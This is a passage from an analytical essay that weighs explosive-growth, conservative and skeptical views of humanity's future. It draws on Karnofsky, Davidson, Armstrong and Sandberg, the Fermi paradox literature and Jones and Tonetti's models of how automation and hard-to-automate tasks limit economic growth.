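Karnofsky replies to the conservative view with a timeline of the galaxy. It runs from the beginning of the universe until a civilization from Earth has filled the galaxy, and allows about 1.4 billion years for that expansion. He says the difference between his view and the conservative one "isn't even a pixel". If the timeline were 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 7.6 million years. A delay of 500 years would take up about one fifteen-thousandth of a pixel, and a delay of 100,000 years about one seventy-sixth.

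On the timeline, the conservative view places people alive today at almost the same extraordinary moment as the explosion view does. This is a good answer to the complaint that the explosion view must be wrong because it makes our time so extraordinary. Anyone who expects humanity to fill the galaxy, even after a long delay, has to accept that they live unusually early in its history.

But the timeline gives no reason to expect the change in this century, which is the point in dispute. Someone in the year 1000 could have drawn the same chart, wrongly predicted an explosion by 1100, and pointed out that a delay of a thousand years would be invisible on it. An argument that works equally well in every century cannot favour one of them, so its Bayes factor between the explosion view and the conservative view is about 1. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view lacks "the same urgency for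 our generation".

### What would have to happen before 2100

The rest of the century is longer than the history of AI research, and the field is now much larger. Davidson estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grew by about 11% a year over the two decades before his report. If it has kept growing at that rate, more than half of all AI research was done in the past seven years. Even if the number of researchers never rose again, they would do more than seven times as much work by 2100 as the field has done since 1956.

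Davidson accounts for this by treating each 1% increase in total research to date as one try. AI research has been growing by 11% a year, while US research as a whole grew by 4.3%, so one year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. If the chance was 1/300 in the first ordinary year, this gives a 28% chance of AGI by 2100, provided AI research keeps growing at the same rate. Annual research would then be more than 2,000 times its present level by the end of the century, which is hard to imagine unless machines do most of it. If research effort stays at its present level, the chance is about 10%. This is lower than the 17% from counting calendar years, because the heavy effort so far counts as more failed tries and each further year adds a smaller percentage to the total.

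Counting computing power instead has a larger effect in the near term. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 15% if each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system counts as a try. His lower spending assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

A conservative must therefore believe that 74 more years of research on this scale won't produce the missing ideas, and that AI systems will do little to help find them. They must also believe that neither AI below human level nor any other technology will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution in that time. All of this could be true. But on Davidson's formula with a start in 1956, someone who is 99% sure that AGI won't arrive by 2100 must put the chance of success in the field's first year at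 about 1 in 7,300. That implies the field had only a 1.4% chance of succeeding within its first century. Davidson finds it hard to justify a first-year chance below 1 in 3,000 from the record of other research fields. Specific evidence about the limits of AI could still justify that much confidence, but LeCun, who makes one of the best-known cases for such limits, is trying to overcome them within his own career.

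## The view that humanity will never spread through the galaxy

The skeptical view makes a much stronger claim than the conservative one because it covers every century to come, and any machines or other successors that humanity leaves behind. A conservative could be wrong about the date of some technology by a thousand years and still be right about this century. People give largely unrelated reasons for being confident in the skeptical view, and some are much better than others.

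### Bodies and machines

The most familiar reason is that space is hostile to human life. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith find that nobody knows how to provide much of what settlers would need. Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity, and there is no evidence on whether a woman could safely carry a child there or how the child would grow. The soil contains toxic salts. Settlers would also have to recycle their air, water and food almost perfectly, which has gone badly even on Earth. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona, for two years. They went hungry, and after 16 months their managers had to pump in oxygen.

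Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, is harsher in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Earth was a better place to live than Mars even right after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

These are good reasons not to expect a Martian city soon, but weaker reasons to think humanity will never spread through the galaxy. The Weinersmiths themselves recommend learning more first and then settling space on a large scale. Most of the obstacles they describe concern human bodies and wouldn't apply to machines, which don't need air or safe pregnancies.

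Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out what such machines would need. They assume that over the next few thousand years people will become able to do anything that nature does and to automate any task they can perform. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak that makes more acorns, so they think a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne design from 1980, which would take 500 years to copy itself.

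The energy would come from the sun. Machines on Mercury would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit. There it would be made into more solar collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. If each batch takes five years to process and half the planet's material is usable, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four years. The collectors would then surround the sun and power launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a rocket only for braking.

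| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of probe with a 30-gram machine | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches, 30-gram machines | Time with 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

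The fusion probes need the most energy, 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. The collectors capture a third of that, and the launchers use half of what is captured, so the launches take about six hours of sunlight. Settling only our own galaxy would be easier, because the probes could travel far more slowly. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in a million years.

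Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. They calculate that getting one probe to each of the most distant galaxies would require launching about 31. But that number rises exponentially with dust density, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 7 × 10¹⁴. Dust is a smaller problem for slow probes within the galaxy, though space between the stars is dustier than space between galaxies.

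The calculation answers the objection that star travel would take too much energy, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could build the machines. Nobody has made a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that still works after thousands of years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is easier to show that a device breaks no law of physics than to estimate when, or whether, people could build it.

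### Could technology stop short?

Bostrom tries to close this gap with his Technological Completion Conjecture. He suggests that unless people effectively stop doing science and developing technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions can bring one capability forward and delay another, but general progress eventually makes it possible to develop even a neglected technology with little effort.

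He sees two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continues. The conjecture also doesn't apply if research ends, as it might in Jones's Empty Planet scenario, where a shrinking population runs out of new ideas. And people who have a capability may choose not to use it.

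Bostrom uses similar reasoning against a permanent plateau. If technology stopped for good near its present level, humanity would have reached its final condition just when that condition was changing faster than ever before. He finds this implausible, especially since researchers can already foresee particular advances, such as drugs that slow ageing. He says anyone who doubts these advances should ask whether they doubt that people will ever achieve them or only that it will happen soon, since someone who thinks 50 years is too short may not think the same of 10,000.

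A plateau somewhat above today's level avoids the coincidence, but something would still have to stop technology there. As far as Bostrom can tell, the laws of physics wouldn't. Difficulty alone wouldn't either, because people can work through a long series of feasible steps if they have enough time. The technology would have to work only as one enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and can't be built by trial and error or tested in parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow has argued that safety measures can make complex systems less safe, because they add new ways to fail. But such a barrier would still have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route to a radically different human condition.

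Humanity could also choose to stop developing technology, but every country and every secret laboratory would have to comply for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom suspects that if governments enforced this with worldwide surveillance or by altering people's motives, they would change the human condition beyond recognition.

His argument is convincing against an accidental plateau. It is weaker as a case for settling the galaxy, because a civilization could go far beyond today's technology and still never leave the solar system. Interstellar probes also come closer than most technologies to the kind of difficulty he describes. Engineers could test self-copying machines on nearby asteroids, but they would have to wait decades or centuries to learn whether a probe had worked at another star. Still, a few hundred failed attempts of a thousand years each would take less than a thousandth of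 the Earth's age.

### Would nobody choose to go?

Perhaps people will be able to settle the galaxy but not want to. Most people today have no wish to live on Mars, and a rich civilization might find more to enjoy at home.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this reason holds only if everyone agrees. If launching probes takes a tiny share of a civilization's energy, a small group can launch them alone. Some groups, such as the British Interplanetary Society, already want to. Others might leave to escape persecution or protect themselves against a nearby exploding star. Suppose a future civilization contains 100 groups with the means to launch probes, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

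The groups would not be independent if one government controlled them all. But a government that wanted to keep everyone at home would have to stop every launch, because a few escaped probes could become billions. Armstrong and Sandberg think the safest way to prevent an escape would be to place "police probes" around other stars first, so a civilization determined not to expand might still fill the galaxy with its machines.

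That reasoning probably underestimates what a government with very advanced technology could do. If it monopolised the power supply around the sun, it could monitor the launchers without travelling. For the skeptic to be right, the monopoly would have to last as long as the civilization itself, and no later government could change its mind. This is possible, and perhaps more plausible than billions of years of voluntary agreement.

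### Could settlements last?

Karnofsky also lists the possibility that people reach other planets but cannot maintain a presence on many of them for billions of years. Settlements on Earth have often failed. The Norse colonies in Greenland, for example, died out after more than four centuries.

Losing a settlement matters less when there are others nearby. Suppose each settlement has an independent 10% chance of dying out in any thousand years. A lone settlement would then have about a 35% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. With ten settlements, the chance that all die in the same thousand years is 1 in 10 billion, and any survivors can resettle the places that were lost. The network keeps growing as long as the average settlement founds more than one lasting successor.

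This arithmetic fails if a single cause, such as a war or a hidden flaw in machines built to the same design, can destroy every settlement. Distance gives some protection against a war, but none against a flaw that every machine already carries. Settlements that spread across the galaxy and then vanished would still refute the claim that humanity will never get that far, though they would not be the stable galactic civilization that Karnofsky has in mind.

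### Dying out first, or arriving second

The skeptical view would most simply come true if humanity went extinct and no intelligent machines survived. Requiring that no machines survive excludes much of the danger from AI. The other causes on Ord's list carry a combined risk of about 9% over the next century.

A risk of that size matters more the longer humanity stays on one planet. At 9% a century, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 62% over 500 years, but only about 1 in 10⁴¹ over 100,000 years. Anyone who expects settlement to take that long must therefore expect either that the risk will fall or that settlement will probably never happen. Bostrom thinks the risk might fall, because a civilization that has survived the invention of its most dangerous technologies and lives on several worlds is much harder to destroy. If the risk does fall, most of the danger lies in the next few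 centuries.

Another civilization could also take the galaxy before humanity does. Karnofsky replies that none seems to have done so in 13.8 billion years, and that even on his very slow estimate humanity would need only about 1.5 billion more years. Aliens might already be hiding here, ready to stop us. But they would have to leave the energy of all the stars we can see unused, or use it in a way we can't detect, even though it would help them defend themselves.

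Karnofsky judges that the reasons for "never" together have a probability above 50%, but are not overwhelmingly likely. For example, if there were five independent reasons, each with a 15% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one would be enough would be about 56%. For that chance to reach 99%, each reason would need a chance of about 60%. None of the five is that strong, so a skeptic who wants near-certainty needs other evidence.

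### The empty sky

The best candidate for evidence of this view is the Fermi paradox. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and many of its planets are older than the Earth. Even fairly slow ships could settle it in 50 million to a billion years, which is short compared with its age of about 10 billion. If civilizations are common, some should have arrived long ago, yet we have seen no sign of them. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilizations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us too, which makes their absence even harder to explain.

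A skeptic has a ready explanation. Something always prevents civilizations from spreading, and it will stop humanity as well.

This explanation is needed only if there are many civilizations to explain away. People usually estimate the number with the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that we could detect. R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets where life begins, the share of those where it becomes intelligent, and the share of intelligent species that send out detectable signals. L is the number of years they keep sending them. Most people put in a best guess for each factor and often get an answer in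 the hundreds or higher.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from relying on single best guesses. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a civilization at any one star is equally likely to be 1 in a billion or 1 in 10¹⁵. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the average of the two cases is about 50 civilizations. Yet there is a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty, because in the second case there are almost certainly no civilizations.

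"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a fuller example, in which the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, the product is 1 in a billion, so 100 billion stars would have an average of 100 civilizations. The chance that all the stars are empty is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to bring the product close to zero.

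Sandberg and colleagues then do the same with the real equation. The result depends mostly on how often life begins. Nobody knows this rate, and it could depend on a very improbable arrangement of molecules. They centre it on a generous one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilizations is 27 million, yet there is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they draw the factors from other people's published guesses instead, those chances fall to 30% and 10%.

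Those figures don't account for our failure to detect other civilizations. Finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52% to 53%. Adding the assumption that civilizations spread, so that one would probably have reached us by now, raises it to 99.6%. The corresponding chances that we are alone in the observable universe are 39% and 85%.

The highest figures are weak evidence against the skeptic's view because they depend on travel between stars being possible, which the skeptic denies. If such travel is impossible, the absence of visitors is no evidence that civilizations are rare.

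The figures from before that step are more useful because they give a rough Bayes factor. If no civilization can ever spread, an unsettled galaxy is certain. If every civilization spreads, the galaxy is unsettled only if no other civilization arose in time, which has a probability of roughly 40% to 50% on their assumptions. An unsettled galaxy is therefore only about 2 to 2.5 times as probable if spreading is impossible as it is if every civilization spreads. If single best guesses replaced the ranges, the factor could exceed 10⁴³. Sandberg and colleagues likewise conclude that the empty sky is very weak evidence that interstellar travel is impossible or that humanity will soon die out.

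### Does humanity count as evidence?

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that Sandberg and colleagues ignore humanity. The Drake equation counts us too, so an estimate far below one civilization for the whole observable universe fits badly with the fact that we exist.

The usual reply, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, is that we can't infer how common life is from our own existence, because only people who exist can ask. Baak and Snoek compare this to watching a coin land heads many times and refusing to conclude anything because the tosses have already happened. They instead consider how probable it was beforehand that at least one civilization would arise. If the expected number of civilizations is n, this probability is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. They reject values of n below 0.051, which make the probability less than 5%.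 In their own rerun of the calculation, excluding these values cuts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%, and in the galaxy from 48% to 32%.

Their figure for the galaxy would strengthen the skeptic's case slightly, to a Bayes factor of three or a little more. Their figure for the observable universe would strengthen it further, but only to the extent that civilizations in other galaxies could have reached us. But the observable universe is only the part whose light has had time to arrive. If the whole universe is vastly larger, some civilizations would still exist and find themselves alone even if there were far fewer than one per observable universe. Whether people in that position should be surprised is an old dispute about how to reason from one's own existence, and a calculation with the Drake equation can't settle it.

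### Civilizations that expand

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different puzzle, the question of why we exist so early. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, but the universe is less than 14 billion years old.

One argument starts from the assumption that life had to pass several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Doubling the available time roughly doubles the chance of each step, so with six steps it multiplies the chance of passing them all by about 64 (2⁶). Long-lived planets should therefore produce most civilizations. Doctors use the same mathematics for cancer, because a cell usually needs several rare mutations before it becomes cancerous. More than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are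 fewer than three hard steps and planets around long-lived stars are unsuitable for advanced life.

Hanson and colleagues explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history by proposing a deadline after which no new civilizations can arise. They suggest that some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there. The deadline comes when grabby civilizations have filled the universe.

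The model needs three numbers, each of which they estimate from something people can observe:

- The number of hard steps comes from the history of the Earth. Steps that happen to succeed in time should be spread fairly evenly over the 5.4 billion years in which the planet can support life. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, and complex life has about 1.1 billion left, which suggests roughly 12 steps or 4. They use six as a cautious middle value.
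- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from today's date, on the assumption that we are a typical example of a civilization that might become one.
- Their speed comes from the fact that we see none. If one set out from a billion light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, we could watch it approach for 9 billion years. At three quarters of the speed of light, we could watch for only about 330 million years before it arrived. An empty sky therefore suggests that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

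On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. This would leave humanity plenty of time to settle its own galaxy first. The estimates also remove most of the skeptic's argument from the empty sky, because if civilizations expand almost as fast as light, nearly all observers will see an empty sky even if expansion is common.

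Hanson and colleagues call their model oversimplified. It also assumes that humanity has some chance of expanding, so it can't be used to show that we are able to. The puzzle of why humanity appeared so early would also largely disappear if planets around small stars were uninhabitable, for example because of stellar flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if life has to develop much as it did on Earth, and that life on ocean worlds might be safe from most such dangers.

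*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion has to be visible. If civilizations can spread without changing how their regions look, observations of the sky constrain how conspicuous they are more than how many of them expand. Armstrong and Sandberg had already argued that occupying the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Hanson and colleagues also allow that civilizations might change the look of their regions only subtly. In that case civilizations could expand more slowly, and astronomers might find the borders of their regions as long circular arcs in the sky.

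### Why finding life would be bad news

Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever keeps dead matter from becoming a galactic civilization. If the improbable step is behind us, in the origin of life or of intelligence, the absence of visible alien civilizations is no reason to fear for our future, but if it is still ahead, most civilizations like ours fail.

Sandberg and colleagues place the filter in the past because that is where the uncertainty is greatest. When they take into account the lack of any sign of alien civilizations, their median estimate for the share of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by little more than a factor of two. They would change their minds if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

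Finding life elsewhere could be evidence that the filter lies ahead of us. If microbes on Mars had arisen separately from life on Earth, then life would have begun on two neighbouring planets, and Sandberg and colleagues think the origin of life is the step most likely to be rare. As an invented example, suppose someone gives odds of 1:4 that the filter lies ahead, and thinks the discovery is five times as probable if it does as if it doesn't. The discovery would raise their odds to 5:4, a probability of about 0.56. The filter might still be behind us, in a later step such as the development of complex cells or intelligence. Microbes that had travelled from Earth on a meteorite would be no evidence about where the filter lies.

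Finding another civilization would be far worse news, because it would have passed every step that we have. Karnofsky says that signs of one in the galaxy would move him a long way towards the skeptical view, since whatever had stopped others from expanding would probably stop us. In Hanson and colleagues' model, we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations, which stay at home, for every grabby one, which expands. Humanity's own chance of expanding would then be below 1 in 10,000. For us to expect one that is active now, that chance would have to be below 1 in 10 million, even if civilizations last a million years on average. These figures depend on the details of the model, but whatever the details, the more quiet civilizations there are, the less likely we are to expand.

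### The years to 2100

Most of the reasons for thinking humanity will never spread through the galaxy concern distances, motives or rivals that have no effect on economic growth before 2100. Even if the world's energy use grew by 30% a year until then, it would reach only about a hundred-thousandth of the sun's output. Much of the industry using that energy would have to be in space, because the Earth couldn't shed the heat, but all of it could stay within the solar system.

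Only two of the reasons directly concern the years to 2100. If humanity dies out without a successor this century, the collapse view is also right. If all technology stops close to its present level, an explosion becomes very unlikely.

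## Whether hard-to-automate tasks would hold growth back

Many economists accept that AI will become extremely capable but doubt that it will bring explosive growth. Their main reason is that production depends on weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly. Jones gives the example of the iPhone. Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell it and look after the customers, and much of the value can be lost if any of these steps fails. Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Jones (2025) credits the economist William Baumol with the insight that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

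### How a slow task limits the rest

Growth economists usually describe weak links with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For an economy with two groups of tasks, it looks like this:

Y = [a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + b × Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, X and Z are the amounts of each group of tasks, and a and b measure how important each group is. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one group makes up for less of the other. If X becomes 1% cheaper relative to Z, firms use about σ% more of it relative to Z. If Z never grows, unlimited X gives unlimited output when σ is above 1, but output can't rise past a limit set by Z when σ is below 1.

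At σ = 0.5 the inner exponents equal −1, and the function becomes much simpler:

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

A journey works the same way, because the times of its stages add up. If someone spends 2% of their travel time on a train and the rest on foot, an infinitely fast train would get them there only 2% sooner. If the train took up half the time, an infinitely fast one would double their average speed. Computer engineers use this rule, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up one part of it.

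Suppose tasks that make up a share s of all spending become unlimited. For any σ below 1, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which equals 1/(1−s) when σ = 0.5. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US output, and to all work that someone could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third.

| Tasks that become unlimited | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
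|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of spending | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Economists who expect slow change point to the top rows, where infinitely good software makes the country about 2% richer, while people who expect an explosion point to the bottom row. At σ = 0.5, output doubles every time the remaining share halves, so going from 98% to 99% automation raises output by the same factor as going from zero to 50%. The effect on annual growth also depends on how fast automation happens. A hundredfold gain would add a little over 6% a year if spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, but almost 30% a year if it took 18 years.

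The formula probably understates the gains, because it holds the rest of the economy fixed. If machines took over half of all work at no cost, the people and equipment freed could move to the other half. If they were as productive there as those already doing that work, the twofold gain at σ = 0.5 would become fourfold. Retraining office workers as electricians takes time, so the gain would lie between twofold and fourfold, at least for the first few years.

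### Is the elasticity really below 1?

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Nobody has measured it directly, so they rely on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. The average in one review of those studies is 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits for σ, because firms that face higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

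They find further support in what businesses pay for computers. If σ were above 1, the collapse in the price of computing would have led firms to buy so much more of it that computers' share of income rose. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, but it has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now use vastly more computing power.

This is good evidence that cheap computing has not replaced everything else so far. It is weaker evidence about the distant future, since firms can sometimes redesign a product or process so it no longer needs the slow task. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling soil, that people have always had to do in some form. In their model, methods for a task can improve, but the task never goes away.

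The elasticity between tasks, σ, measures how well one task can substitute for another, which is separate from whether a machine can replace a person. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task. A low σ therefore means that every task has to get done, whether by a person or a machine. If machines could do them all, people would no longer be a weak link.

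### Seventy years of automation

To judge how fast weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth. In their model, a firm hands a task to machines as soon as machines are cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes in later years, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. A graduate with no computer is probably little better at inverting a matrix today than one in 1950. This gives a simple formula:

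productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' advantage

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of productivity growth. The machines' advantage is how many percentage points a year faster they improve than people. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was −0.1% a year, the machines' advantage was 3.6 points, and capital earned 35% of income. Together, these figures account for total factor productivity growth of about 1.2% a year.

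Jones and Tonetti take most of their data from official statistics, but no agency records what share of tasks machines perform. They therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that firms have needed since at least 1950 and that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On these estimates, firms automated an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

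Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept getting better. Productivity growth would have been 87% lower. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the work, but the other two thirds would have limited growth. The share of income going to those machines would have fallen almost to zero, much as the share going to computers is shrinking now.

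The 87% figure is fragile. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5. A share above 100% would mean that productivity would have declined without new automation. In a February 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti had put automation's share of growth at around half and the machines' advantage at 5 points, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The results depend even more on ChatGPT's answers. If firms automated tasks at half the rate it estimated, the calculated advantage of machines drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change.

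### Two simulated futures

The two simulations of future growth add research to the model, so automation leads to more ideas, and ideas lead to better machines and more automation. Both assume ideas get harder to find about as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated. One simulation continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

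| | The past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation three times, because it isn't clear from history what will happen to the last few tasks. In one version, machines take over every task and growth eventually explodes. In another, people always have to do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which they set at 0.5% a year. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. When the past pattern continues, growth looks the same in all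 three versions for the next 75 years.

For the version in which the human share shrinks towards zero, they derive a test for whether growth explodes. The test compares the degree of increasing returns, Φ, with 1:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

If people improve by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7%, σ is 0.3 and output growth is 3%, then Φ is just below 1. Growth then never explodes, but it rises over a very long time to 19% a year. With a slightly higher automation rate, Φ would exceed 1 and growth would explode. Because the 1.7% rate comes from ChatGPT, the model can't show whether growth will ever explode. It is more informative about this century, because either outcome takes a very long time to arrive when Φ is close to 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, Φ is about 2 and growth clearly explodes.

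The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, and American incomes have grown more slowly than that since. Its dates should therefore move later by however many years the speed-up in growth is delayed. The results are also still changing. In slides from May 2026, Jones showed a new run of the fast case in which growth passes 13% on its way up, while the slow case barely changed.

Jones said in a June interview with Stanford GSB (2026) that he goes back and forth between the two. In his essay "A.I. and Our Economic Future", published this summer in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he argues that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His slides use radiologists as a warning against hasty predictions. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read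 scans better. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the dangers forward. An economy gets rich only after it has strengthened nearly all its links, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system. If Jones is right, slow growth over the next few decades would be little evidence against a collapse.

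### An estimate from 2024

Economists who doubt that AI will have large effects often cite an earlier and much lower figure. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving. He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks. He assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy, and would cut costs there by about 14%. Total factor productivity would then rise by less than 0.7% over the decade, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year.

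Two of Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. The 23% came from a study of the cost of computer vision, and AI has become far cheaper since. Research by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of using a language model has fallen roughly a thousandfold (abstract in Taylor, 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). The cost saving came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people write documents or answer customers, but AI agents now carry out some long tasks by themselves. Jones's example is Claude Opus 4.5, already an older model, which did better than any human on a two-hour programming exam that its developer, Anthropic, gives to job applicants.

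Updating the inputs raises the estimate, but not to explosive growth. If AI affected half of all work and halved its cost within ten years, the same method would give a gain of 25%, or a little over 2% a year. The method leaves out any feedback from AI speeding up research or from output being invested in more machines. Those omissions were reasonable for a forecast to 2034, but they make the estimate of almost no use for predicting growth in 2100.

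### When machines can do every task

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replied to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. He thinks they measured past automation well, but that nothing about their model is particularly "AI" and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes to the model, most of which would make it predict faster growth.

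One objection is that in the model, new ideas improve machines at every task together, while real inventors should concentrate on the weak links. A weak link is scarce and therefore expensive, so whoever removes it can make a fortune. But inventors had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, so the rate of 1.7% a year already includes their best efforts to automate the most expensive tasks.

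Coey's argument is stronger when he doubts that numbers from the past will still hold. AI might weaken the tendency of ideas to get harder to find by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, though nobody knows whether it has this effect. Jones and Tonetti represent that tendency by setting φ in the equation for new ideas to −2. If AI raised φ to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in their slow case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode eventually.

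He also proposes adding digital workers, a kind of labour that grows with investment instead of births. Arguably the model already contains them, since its machines can replace people completely at any task. But it leaves out generality, the ability of one machine to learn many tasks. Past machines lacked this ability, so each removed a few weak links and left the others as they were. If an AI system that masters one job can learn the next with little extra effort, the many remaining tasks could be automated quickly instead of over decades. The record since 1950 includes no such machine.

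The blogger who expects at least 30% growth by 2040 makes this kind of argument. He thinks general-purpose robots will match typical workers around the end of this decade, and that Jones's own model would then produce growth as fast as he expects. He therefore disputes only the dates that go into the model. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that matter for growth.

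Whether hard-to-automate tasks would hold growth back depends on what growth means. Steel mills and chip factories could multiply without human-run kindergartens, at least for a long time. But suppose people insist on human teachers, nurses and athletes, and spend 95% of their income on them because everything else has become so cheap. Output of machine-made goods could then grow by 50% a year and add only 2.5 percentage points to GDP growth. The official figures would look normal even while industry was expanding fast enough to transform human life.

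Full automation would not guarantee explosive growth either. If machines do everything, the economy grows as fast as they can produce more machines:

growth of the machine stock = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − wear and tear

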